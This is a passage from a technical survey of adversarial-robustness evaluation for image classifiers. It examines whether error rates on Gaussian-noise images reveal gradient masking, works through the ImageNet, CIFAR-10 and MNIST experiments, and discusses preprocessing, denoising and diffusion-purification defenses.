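To their knowledge, Mahmood and colleagues were the first to observe masking in classifiers without a defense, though Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) had reported a similar case in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*. They studied a training method that protects the privacy of people in the training data by limiting how much any one example can change the weights and adding noise to each update. With some settings, PGD's success rate on handwritten digits stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. An earlier group had taken a similar plateau as a sign that private training makes networks more robust.

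### Six ImageNet defenses in noise

The evidence that noise exposes masking in practice comes mainly from one experiment. Ford and colleagues took six kinds of defense for ImageNet classifiers and measured their accuracy on pictures with Gaussian noise:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each color value to one of a few levels.
- JPEG compression saves the picture in a compressed format, which discards fine detail, and opens it again.
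- Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the picture.
- Total variance minimization drops random pixels and rebuilds the picture as a smoother one that fits those that remain.
- Representation-guided denoising passes the picture through a network that has learned to remove perturbations, with the classifier's own internal responses as the guide.
- Random resizing and padding changes the size of the picture and adds a random border.

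They ran ten trials for each point on their plot and drew error bars of one standard deviation. For comparison, they included an ImageNet network that they had trained on images with noise up to σ = 0.4. None of the six defenses did better in noise than the undefended classifier.

On ImageNet, the comparison network was much more accurate in noise than the ordinary network. It correctly classified 67.5% of the Gaussian-noise images in the corruption benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, averaged over five severities, against 40.3% for the ordinary network. But this gap depends on how the noisy images are stored. On the public version of the benchmark, which stores them as compressed JPEGs, the comparison network scored 40.3% and the ordinary network 36.6%. A team that tested a defense only on those files would learn little from its failure to improve, since even a network trained on noise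 might show almost no improvement there.

A separate plot covers the CIFAR-10 networks, including one that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained. That network provides the positive control missing from the ImageNet experiment, since it shows how a working defense behaves in noise. Ford and colleagues also give exact figures for three other kinds of noise in the corruption benchmark. Speckle noise grows with pixel brightness, shot noise imitates the grain of a dark photograph, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

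| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on these pictures by 16 to 24 percentage points, so a real defense made a large difference. The noise-trained network did better still, although it is less robust to worst-case perturbations. It shows how much improvement is possible, but it is too high a bar for judging a defense because a robust classifier may fall well short of it.

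### Could the designers have known?

Ford and colleagues claim that if the designers of these defenses had run such an analysis, they "would have been able to determine that their methods relied on vanishing gradients". The practical part of this claim is right. Anyone could have added noise to the ImageNet test pictures in 2017 or 2018, and the designers would have found that their defense made no difference. Fawzi and colleagues had already published the link between random and worst-case errors in 2016.

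Error counts in noise can't show that a defense relies on vanishing gradients, because a defense that has informative gradients but doesn't work would give the same counts. Diagnosing masked gradients requires both an attack that finds few errors and noise that causes as many errors as it did without the defense. Even together, these results show only that the attack probably missed errors. The cause could be any kind of gradient masking, such as the random gradients produced by random resizing and padding, or just too few attack steps.

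The designers could also have replied that their defense removes small, carefully shaped changes and was never meant to remove heavy noise. Errors in heavy noise don't refute this without the half-space model, and in 2018 nobody had a confirmed ImageNet defense on which to check that model.

The experiment's main weakness is that it includes no working ImageNet defense. Ford and colleagues explain that they couldn't study adversarial training on ImageNet because no robust network was publicly available, and the closest published ones improved robustness only minimally. They chose the six defenses knowing that all six had failed, so a test that no ImageNet defense could pass, even a working one, would have produced the same plot.

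All six defenses also share one design, processing the picture before the classifier sees it, and such processing may interact with noise in its own way. Of the seven gradient-masking defenses that Athalye and colleagues identified, the experiment includes only the input transformations and random resizing and padding, leaving out five others, including thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning and PixelDefend. Even if the six were independent, a test that catches only 61% of useless defenses would still catch all six about one time in twenty.

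How strongly a failed noise test suggests masking depends on how often working defenses fail it too. In the survey by Athalye and colleagues, seven defenses relied on masking and two held up, so the odds that a defense in that group was masked were 7 to 2, or 78%. If every masked defense fails the noise test and half of the working ones do too, a failure raises the odds to 7 to 1, or 88%. If instead only one working defense in ten fails, the odds become 35 to 1, or 97%. A failure adds little to the initial 78% in the first case but is nearly conclusive in the second.

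There is little evidence on how working defenses perform in noise. Of the two adversarially trained networks that Ford and colleagues tested, only the CIFAR-10 one improved. A failed noise test is therefore a good reason to suspect a defense and attack it again with other methods, but it doesn't prove that the defense fails. The skepticism that Ford and colleagues recommend fits the evidence better than the claim that designers could have identified the failure from noise alone.

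### Few uses since 2019

Researchers have rarely used the test since then. There seems to be no published case in which someone ran it on a new defense, the defense failed, and an attack later broke that defense. Such a case would be the most convincing evidence for the test, because nobody would have known when running it whether the defense could be broken.

The clearest later use of the noise test was in support of a defense. In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) cite Ford and colleagues for the principle that a successful defense should also resist Gaussian noise. Their defense permanently sets randomly chosen neurons in a network's early layers to zero, to make the network rely more on an object's shape than on its texture. They tested it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that every network in the comparison classified correctly without noise.

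The ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply once σ passed 8 on the 0–255 scale (about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale). The version that keeps one neuron in ten passed the noise test, as its accuracy held up until about σ = 16 (0.06) and then declined more slowly.

Luo and colleagues also measured distance with the boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's labels and so isn't affected by masking. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier gets wrong and moves step by step toward the original, keeping the image misclassified. The median distances, converted to ℓ2, are about 0.15 for the ordinary network and 0.33 for the defended one. The defended network had both a lower error in noise and a larger distance, as the half-space model predicts.

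The improvement is still modest. A perturbation of length 0.33 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture shifts each color value by about one and a half brightness steps, while defenses are usually claimed to withstand eight. Luo and colleagues make their main claims about attackers who can't see the network's weights, and the noise result establishes little about robustness to attackers who can. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) reports that noise training had already been proposed as a defense and later shown not to work.

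Other researchers have used noise as a weak attack, which is easy to confuse with the noise test. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) adds Gaussian and uniform noise to images, finds that this fools the defended network far less often than gradient attacks do, and treats the result as reassuring. This compares two kinds of attack on the same network, without testing an undefended network. Random perturbations as small as an attacker's rarely cause errors, even when the defense is useless. On the classifier with the scaled scores, small random noise and PGD would both find no errors.

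The usual lists of warning signs for gradient masking don't include error in heavy noise. The seven signs that Boenisch and colleagues collected all concern the behavior of attacks, such as whether more steps find more errors. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defense that shows none of the five most common signs but still owes its apparent robustness to masking. Their result supports adding a check that doesn't depend on attacks.

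The noise test is less suited to catching defenses that work partly but are less robust than claimed. Gomes tested two published CIFAR-10 defenses, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, at 8/255. Their accuracy was 73.5% and 67.5% against PGD, but 39% for both against AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. Undefended networks scored zero against AutoAttack. Gomes concluded that both defenses mask their gradients, although *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) had found none of the five usual signs of masking in either. A classifier that withstands attack on 39% of its images should also do better in noise than an undefended one, so it would pass the test despite the exaggerated claim.

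The noise test might also have missed a prominent failure from 2024. A defense called "ensemble everything everywhere" makes copies of the picture at several resolutions, adds random noise to each, and combines predictions from several layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 11% under their adaptive attack. To show that the defense masks its gradients, they plotted the loss around a picture, which was full of spikes. They also rebuilt the last layer so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found it only 60% of the time.

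This defense adds noise to every picture itself, so its accuracy on noisy pictures might be high whether or not it resists attacks. Finding out would require measuring it, and the result would need careful interpretation.

An earlier version of the report by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the defense look weaker than it was. One of the defense's designers found the error. Attacks can therefore make a defense look either weaker or stronger than it is. Counting misclassified noisy images is a useful second check because it leaves much less room for such mistakes.

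## Robust classifiers that fail the test, and weak ones that pass it

The noise test can give a false alarm, where a robust classifier fails it, or a false pass, where a classifier that isn't robust passes it. Most known examples come from experiments done for other reasons, usually to measure how well networks handle noise, blur and other common image corruptions.

### A network that ignores small changes

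The clearest false alarm comes from a network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and it classifies most digits correctly under such attacks.

Ford and colleagues cite earlier work that explains how a network can resist adversarial attacks on MNIST. Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 (background) or 1 (ink), so a network can compare each pixel with a threshold and keep only whether it is above or below. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, put the threshold at around 0.5. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.3 can raise a background pixel to 0.3 or lower an ink pixel to 0.7. Neither change crosses the threshold, so the rest of the network receives the same picture as before the attack.

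Thresholding the pixels flattens the gradient, as shattered-gradient defenses do, but unlike them it also moves the errors farther from the input. If every pixel is exactly 0 or 1, no change of 0.3 or less can alter the label. The method doesn't carry over to photographs, because many of their color values lie close to any threshold, and a tiny change can push them across it.

The half-space model fails badly for such a network. Suppose that flipping ten pixels is enough to change the label. The attacker has to move each pixel by just over 0.5, so the nearest error is 0.5 away in ℓ∞ and 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6, in ℓ2. If the boundary were flat and randomly oriented, an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.3 in a 784-pixel image would mean an ℓ2 distance of about 6.7. At σ = 0.3 that is 22 standard deviations, so the formula predicts practically no errors in noise.

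Noise at σ = 0.3 gets past the threshold. A background pixel crosses 0.5 when its noise exceeds 1.67 standard deviations, which happens 4.8% of the time, so about 37 of the 784 pixels flip in a typical noisy picture. The threshold restores the original picture only within a cube-shaped safe region around it, and the chance that a noisy copy stays inside that cube is about 2 in 10¹⁷. The network's answer then depends on how its later layers handle scattered specks. Adversarial training probably did little to prepare them for this, because the threshold had already removed the perturbations.

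Ford and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary one on four kinds of random damage:

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, probability 0.2 per pixel | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise limited to the 100 patterns in which digits vary most | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random shifts of the pixels' positions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

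The adversarially trained network makes about seven times as many errors as the ordinary one in Gaussian noise. It also loses most of its accuracy in pepper noise, which sets scattered pixels to an extreme value that a threshold can't undo. It does better only when pixels move without changing their brightness.

### Fifteen ways to damage a digit

Mu and Gilmer tested more defenses on MNIST-C, a benchmark of fifteen corruptions that they selected from 31. They made each corruption severe enough to reduce networks' accuracy but mild enough that people could still read the digits. They tested an ordinary network, three adversarially trained ones, including Mądry and colleagues' own, and two defenses with unusual designs. These two were a capsule network, which groups its neurons into units for parts of an object, and ABS, which classifies with generative models of the digits.

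| Accuracy on MNIST-C | Ordinary network | Three adversarially trained networks | Capsule network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4–98.9% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1–98.4% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 50.3–57.5% | 85.5% | 97.1% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 10.4–44.6% | 19.7% | 98.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 50.1–65.2% | 16.3% | 52.1% |
| Edges only | 67.2% | 79.8–82.6% | 78.5% | 62.8% |
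| Mean of all fifteen | 91.2% | 78.9–81.1% | 77.6% | 82.5% |

Every defense did worse on average than the ordinary network, and the adversarially trained ones made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors.

Thresholding would account for much of this pattern. Shot noise grows with brightness, so it leaves a black background black and rarely dims ink enough to cross the threshold. Impulse noise turns pixels fully black or white, which thresholding can't undo. Brightening the image raises the background, and once the background passes 0.5, every pixel counts as ink. One adversarially trained network scored 10.4% on brightened digits, about what guessing would achieve.

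The threshold can't explain every result in the table, since the capsule network, which had no adversarial training, also collapses in accuracy on brightness and fog. ABS beats the ordinary network on impulse noise but recognizes only 24% of digits with an inverted stripe down the middle, compared with 91% for the ordinary network.

MNIST-C contains no Gaussian noise, so these results aren't strictly the noise test, but they show how much the choice of noise matters. With shot noise, the ordinary network already classifies 98.3% of images correctly, which leaves almost no room for a defense to improve, so a tester would learn little. With impulse noise, the same three defenses appear to fail badly.

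### False alarm or fair warning

Whether the test gave the wrong answer on the MNIST network depends on what it was used to check. Mądry and colleagues claimed that the network resists changes of up to 0.3 in ℓ∞, and it does. A tester who saw 78.2% against 96.9% and concluded that PGD must have missed nearby errors would be wrong about that claim.

Ford and colleagues draw another lesson, that a defense can overfit to one norm and that future work would be stronger if it also showed improvement on other kinds of altered pictures. Mu and Gilmer likewise say an advantage of their benchmark is that it detects "undesirable solutions which overfit" to robustness in a single norm. On this reading, the noise result is a fair warning, because a network whose answer changes when a few pixels flip has not learned to recognize digits in the way its robustness figure suggests.

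This is a good reason to be unimpressed by the MNIST network, but the noise test was proposed as a way to find false claims, and the claim made for this network was true, so the result is a false alarm. The same explanation doesn't work for photograph classifiers, because photographs aren't nearly black and white. If the designers of a photograph classifier claim ℓ∞ protection and it fails the test, they need a different explanation for the failure.

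### The ranking reversed on ImageNet

Adversarial training seemed to avoid this problem on color photographs, because it improved the CIFAR-10 network's performance in noise. Results on ImageNet are less favorable. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) compared several versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*.

The first version of the classifier was trained normally. The second was trained further on pictures, half of which had Gaussian noise added at σ = 0.5. For the third, Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate the noise that most confuses the classifier, with the noise for each pixel drawn independently. They then trained the classifier against this noise while the generator kept adapting. The fourth was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another group.

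The noise column in the table is calculated from the average accuracies that Rusak and colleagues report on all fifteen ImageNet corruptions and on the twelve that aren't noise. These two averages determine the average for the three noise corruptions to within about half a percentage point.

| Training | Clean | Three noise corruptions | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
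| Ordinary | 75.2% | 26.8% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 58.6% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 64.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 17.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

The adversarially trained network is the most robust of the four under both attacks but the least accurate in noise. The noise test would have rejected the only network whose accuracy hardly falls under attack and approved two that lose more than half their accuracy to an ℓ∞ change of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step.

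Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy on clean pictures by about 15 points, which explains part of the failure. But the network also keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy in noise, 29% compared with 36% for the ordinary network. A larger adversarially trained network, based on ResNet-152, kept about the same share as its ordinary counterpart, 31.4% compared with 33.4%. It also fails, because the test requires a sharp improvement.

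Rusak and colleagues used the benchmark's public JPEG files, on which Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network had gained little. Here, noise training more than doubled accuracy on the same files, so compression doesn't explain the result.

### How far noise training goes

Networks trained on noisy images tend to do better than others when tested on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, as the previous section showed, Ford and colleagues' network trained with σ up to 0.1 beat the adversarially trained one on speckle, shot and impulse noise, although it was less robust to worst-case perturbations. A second network, trained with σ up to 0.4, also beat the adversarially trained one on all three noises, with 84.6% accuracy against 81.8% on speckle noise, for example. But its average accuracy over all kinds of corruption was 74.7%, below the ordinary network's 76.3%.

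Noise training gives some protection against adversarial examples, so it counts as a false pass only if the tester mistakes a large gain in noise tolerance for a large gain in adversarial robustness. This mistake is easy to make with the half-space formula, which assumes that the boundary stays flat and therefore implies that a network tolerating twice as much noise has errors twice as far away.

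Rusak and colleagues' data allow a rough check. They added Gaussian noise to each picture in a random direction, increasing it until the network erred, and recorded the length of the noise. The median length was 39.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50, 74.8 after noise training and 136.7 after training on learned noise, about 3.5 times the ordinary value. If the nearest errors had also moved 3.5 times farther away, the network trained on learned noise should withstand an ℓ2 attack of 0.12 about as well as the ordinary network withstands one of 0.034. Its accuracy would then be about 65%, assuming the ordinary network's accuracy falls linearly with attack size. Its measured accuracy was 50.1%, against 41.1% for the ordinary network, so most of the gain against random noise did not carry over to worst-case attacks.

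A network trained on one kind of corruption can easily pass a test that uses the same kind. When Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned their ordinary MNIST network on a single corruption, it recovered nearly all of its accuracy on that corruption, reaching 98.7% on impulse noise. But training on 30 of the 31 corruptions raised average accuracy on the one left out from 90.4% to only 91.7%. A noise test of a network trained on Gaussian noise therefore mostly measures whether the training worked. Defenses that remove noise from an image before classifying it have a similar advantage.

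### A broken defense with steadier predictions

Hendrycks and Dietterich report in their abstract that a "bypassed adversarial defense" gives substantial robustness to common perturbations. This appears to be a serious false pass, because the defense was already known not to work when they tested it.

Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defense designed for large ImageNet classifiers, trains a network to give similar scores to a picture and an adversarially altered copy of it. Engstrom and colleagues bypassed it in 2018. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a public ResNet-50 trained this way for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The network's average probability of changing its answer under a slight disturbance was 41% lower than without the defense, and a measure of how much its five most likely labels change places was 40% lower.

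Neither quantity is the error rate in noise. The benchmark, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. Two of its ten kinds of change are noise, and the others include blur, snow, rotation and sideways shifts of one pixel at a time. For noise, the measurement compares the network's answer on each noisy frame with its answer on the clean picture, while for the other changes it compares the answers on neighboring frames.

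Neither comparison depends on whether the classifier's answers are correct. A classifier that called every picture a toucan would never change its answer, so it would get a perfect score despite a very high error rate in noise. Real networks can also rank differently on the two measures. VGG-19, an older network, changed its answer less often than ResNet-18 across the ten disturbances but was less accurate on corrupted pictures.

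The disturbances in ImageNet-P are also deliberately small, while the noise test needs large noise. The 41% is an average over all ten disturbances, so it doesn't show how the defense did on noise alone. Rusak and colleagues cite the finding as an improvement on the corruption benchmark, ImageNet-C, but Hendrycks and Dietterich report the figures for the stability benchmark, ImageNet-P. Adversarial Logit Pairing may well be a weak defense that passes the noise test, but confirming this would require adding heavy noise to the images and counting the wrong labels.

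### The claim that the two are independent

If robust networks can fail in noise and weak ones can do well, adversarial robustness and robustness to noise might be unrelated. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) claim to prove that the two attributes in the title are independent.

Their pictures came from ImageNet, grouped into five broad classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish) of ten thousand pictures each. They first chose a set of common perturbations, dropping those that did little harm and merging those that behaved alike. For instance, training on Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or speckle noise made a network robust to all three, so they kept only Gaussian noise. The final ten were Gaussian noise, interference artifacts, hidden patches, blur, contrast, brightness, color, shifts, rotations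 and upside-down pictures.

Laugros and colleagues trained six copies of ResNet-18. One had ordinary training, one trained on ten common perturbations, and four had adversarial training, each with a different attack. They measured robustness as accuracy on perturbed pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss. Averaged over the ten perturbations, the ordinary network scored 0.85 and the adversarially trained ones scored between 0.84 and 0.85. The researchers conclude that adversarial training doesn't help with common perturbations.

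The averages are equal because gains and losses cancel. The table compares the ordinary network with the one adversarially trained with PGD.

| Robustness score | Ordinary | Adversarial (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Interference artifacts | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shifts | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

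Adversarial training greatly improved performance under noise and blur but reduced it under shifts and changes in contrast and brightness. All four adversarially trained networks scored between 0.91 and 0.96 under Gaussian noise. Adversarial training and performance under these perturbations are therefore not independent, and the average effect depends on how many perturbations of each kind are tested.

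The same group made a similar point about other benchmarks in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021). They trained a separate network on each of the fifteen ImageNet corruptions and measured how much that training helped with each of the others. Noises, blurs and other damage to fine texture overlapped heavily, so a benchmark with many of them gives higher scores to networks that resist that type of damage. Four networks that other researchers had made robust to corruptions improved by 10 to 22 points on the eight most overlapping corruptions but by only 5 to 10 on the remaining seven. By this reasoning, the 2019 average would have favored adversarial training if the list had included three noises and four blurs.

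The 2019 experiment is therefore mostly reassuring about false alarms in the noise test, which uses only Gaussian noise. However, the score is accuracy in noise divided by clean accuracy, so a defense can score much better without making fewer errors in noise. For example, a network with 70% clean accuracy and a score of 0.95 gets 66.5% of noisy pictures right, while the ordinary network, with 83% clean accuracy and a score of 0.81, gets 67% right.

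The experiment also contains the clearest false pass. The network trained on all ten perturbations scored 0.96 in Gaussian noise, as high as the best adversarially trained network, so it would have passed a check based on noise error alone. When the attacker could use the network's own gradients, it scored between 0.01 and 0.08, practically the same as the ordinary network.

A tester using the half-space model can avoid that mistake by working from the error rate itself, not just the improvement. A score of 0.96 means that noise causes errors on about 4% of the pictures the network would otherwise get right. For a flat boundary, 4% corresponds to a distance of 1.75σ, or 0.7 if the noise is as heavy as σ = 0.4. The weakest attacks in the experiment shift each color value by 0.005 on the 0–1 scale. In a picture of ImageNet's usual 224 × 224 pixels, if the boundary is randomly oriented, that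 shift has about the same effect as an ℓ2 step of 1.5 straight toward it. To withstand the shift, the network would need a noise error rate of roughly 5 in 100,000, about 700 times lower than 4%.

The *PRBench* comparison described earlier also found a mainly one-way relationship, but only for small perturbations. Rusak and colleagues report no agreement in the literature on whether adversarial training helps with common corruptions, and their own ImageNet networks are evidence that it may not.

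Differences between these experiments could explain some of the conflict. Laugros and colleagues used five broad classes and a score that ignores lost clean accuracy, while Rusak and colleagues used all thousand classes and plain accuracy. Adversarially trained networks improved in noise on CIFAR-10 and on the five-class images, but not on MNIST or full ImageNet. These are too few data sets to estimate how often robust classifiers fail the test, but of the two rates assumed in the previous section, they make one half more realistic than one in ten. At a rate of one half, a failed test adds little evidence of masking.

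### When noise training does protect

Noise training would be a good defense if it brought the error rate in noise close enough to zero. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested it on a task with unlimited training data. The classifier has to decide whether a curve on a 60 × 60 grid crosses itself. A program draws each curve and works out the correct answer, so no pictures are mislabeled.

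A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, classified 98.75% of new images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 12.9% under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.15. A network trained on the same number of images with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08 was 92.8% accurate under the same attack. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, 32 times the attacker's limit.

Kindermans and Staats attribute the gain to where the training pictures lie. Clean drawings occupy a thin region in the space of all possible pictures, and an ordinary network is never trained on pictures just outside it. Adding noise to the training pictures widens the region until it includes the attacker's pictures. The remaining errors are mostly on hard cases, such as curves that barely touch or barely miss themselves.

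The half-space formula fits this result. An error distance of 0.15 at σ = 0.08 requires a noise error rate of about 3%, which a network with 66 million training pictures can plausibly reach. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues trained a network with noise at σ = 0.15 and got 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures. The network had memorized its noisy training pictures without learning to handle noise on new ones. If the errors were spread evenly over the test pictures, this 22.5% error rate would put the boundary at a distance of only 0.11.

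More data helps, but larger pictures need more of it. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the pictures to 120 × 120, the noise-trained network kept 96.5% accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.15. With four times as many pixels, the same change per pixel has twice the ℓ2 length. At the doubled limit of 0.30, accuracy was 88.5%, lower than on the smaller pictures. They expect the method to become harder as pictures grow, and don't expect it to scale indefinitely.

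The task is artificial, with two classes and perfect labels, so the figures don't transfer to photographs. But they do indicate how to tell a false pass from a real one in noise-trained networks. Reducing error from the undefended network's 40% to 10% can still leave errors very close to the clean picture. For a real pass, the remaining error rate must be low enough for the distance claimed for the defense.

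## Defenses that alter the input before classifying it

Some defenses leave the classifier unchanged and alter the image before classifying it. They may round the color values, compress the file, remove noise, or use a generative model to redraw the image. All six ImageNet defenses that Ford and colleagues tested in noise were of this kind. How to apply the noise test to such a defense depends on whether the alteration step counts as part of the classifier.

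### One classifier made of two parts

A defense that applies a transformation g and then a classifier f gives a picture x the label f(g(x)). This is a single function from pictures to labels, and its error set contains every picture x for which f mislabels g(x). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to an error set of any shape, so it applies to this one however complicated g is. If the system errs on 30% of the noised copies of a picture at σ = 0.25, at least half of all the noised copies lie within 0.13 of an error.

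These distances are between the original images, which an attacker can alter, so the tester has to add the noise before applying g. Adding it to g(x) would test only f, the undefended classifier, and would make even a working defense look useless. If g makes random choices, the bound holds for each fixed set of choices.

The half-space model still holds if the transformation g is a linear filter, such as a blur. We can write g as a matrix A, so a linear score w · g(x) + b equals (Aᵀw) · x + b. The boundary stays flat, but its distance from the clean picture changes. A blur that removes the fine patterns the classifier relies on makes Aᵀw shorter than w, which moves the boundary away and lowers the error in noise exactly as the formula predicts. Most defenses use nonlinear transformations, which can bend the boundary or break it up close to the clean picture, where an attacker searches.

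### Rounding to eight levels

Suppose a defense rounds every color value to one of eight levels, 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. A value exactly on a level other than 0 or 1 rounds to a different level only if noise moves it by more than half a step, or 0.071. At σ = 0.02, half a step is 3.6 standard deviations, so this happens about 0.04% of the time. At σ = 0.1, it is 0.71 standard deviations, so this happens about 48% of the time.

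Even the smallest noise determines which way a value midway between two levels rounds. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the rounded value over many noised copies.

| | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on a level: chance that noise changes the result | 0.04% | 48% |
| Value on a level: spread after rounding | 0.003 | 0.108 |
| Value midway: chance that noise changes the result | 50% | 58% |
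| Value midway: spread after rounding | 0.071 | 0.108 |

Suppose every value in a CIFAR-10 picture already equals one of the levels the defense rounds to, and a linear classifier's boundary has a random direction and lies 0.04 from the picture. At σ = 0.02, the classifier misclassifies 2.3% of noised copies without rounding and practically none with it. At σ = 0.1, it misclassifies 34% without rounding and 36% with it. A tester who used only the smaller noise would report that the defense removes all errors.

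The defense helps a little for this picture. An attacker has to push individual values over the edge of a step, and pushing the five most influential ones is enough, so the nearest error is about 0.16 away in ℓ2 instead of 0.04. The gain is much larger in ℓ∞, where no change below 0.071 has any effect. Thresholding, which is rounding to two levels, protected the MNIST network in the same way.

The pixel values in a photograph don't lie on the rounding levels. If they are spread evenly over each step, noise at σ = 0.02 moves about 11% of them to another level, by 0.143 each. The noise has a length of 1.11, but it changes the rounded picture by about 2.65. If f's boundary is again 0.04 from the rounded clean picture, the system errs on about 20% of noised copies, averaged over such pictures, so rounding makes the error rate under noise much higher.

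Rounding doesn't hinder the attacker on such pictures either. With a limit of 8/255, about 22% of the values lie close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it in the harmful direction. Each of these jumps 4.6 times as far as the attacker pushed it, so the average shift across all values is 8/255, the same as without rounding. The noise test therefore gives the correct result for rounding on photographs, but a false alarm on pictures whose values already lie on the levels.

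### What a denoiser has practiced on

A denoiser is a network that receives a noisy picture and estimates the clean one. Its designers usually add Gaussian noise to clean pictures and train the network to produce output close to the originals. The noise test adds the same kind of noise, so a defense that uses a denoiser is almost certain to pass, as is a network trained on noise.

Adversarial images differ from the images the denoiser was trained on. The denoiser learned only from noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, which lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 13.9 from the originals. An adversarial perturbation bounded by 8/255 in ℓ∞ has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74, and the training does not determine what the denoiser does with it.

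A denoiser trained on adversarial images can have the opposite problem. Its training rewards it for removing the patterns that attacks produce, not for removing random noise. The representation-guided denoiser, one of the six broken defenses that failed the noise test, was trained this way. But even a denoiser that removed every small perturbation from a clean image could leave heavy noise in place and fail the test.

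*DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of training by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to adversarial pictures and training the denoiser on the result. A detector compares each batch of incoming pictures with clean ones. Batches that look clean go straight to the classifier, and the others pass through the denoiser.

On pictures that the detector accepts, the system makes exactly the same errors as the undefended classifier. Heavy noise will probably trigger the detector, so the noise test would measure the denoiser and would not cover the region nearest the clean pictures.

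The designers argue that this region is safe because they can prove that the error rate on adversarial pictures is at most the error rate on clean ones plus a measure of how much the two distributions differ. An attacker who keeps the difference small to get past the detector therefore also limits the damage. But the measure in the theorem runs from 0 to 2, while an error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information when the difference is large. The detector also uses a different measure, estimated from batches, and they don't prove the bound for that one.

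### Purification

Purification adds noise to the incoming picture and then reconstructs it with a generative model. This is usually a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove Gaussian noise a little at a time and can generate new pictures from pure noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, and reported that it largely outperformed earlier defenses against several strong attacks.

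Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that adversarial and clean pictures become harder to tell apart as more noise is added, so their reconstructions should be alike. Too much noise destroys the picture's content, while too little leaves the perturbation in place.

In practice the noise is too weak to hide the perturbation completely. At σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 1.74 is about seven times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Someone who knew the two candidate pictures could tell which one was under the noise more than 99.9% of the time. The protection therefore depends on what the generative model does with the remaining trace of the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and mostly smooth it or redirect it.

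The reported robustness of these defenses has fallen repeatedly as evaluations improved. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) reported 69.71% accuracy for its purifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) measured 33.7% for the same purifier. Even after further attacks on DiffPure, *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing evaluations insufficient. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of these defenses, and that recent work instead computes exact gradients through the whole reconstruction.

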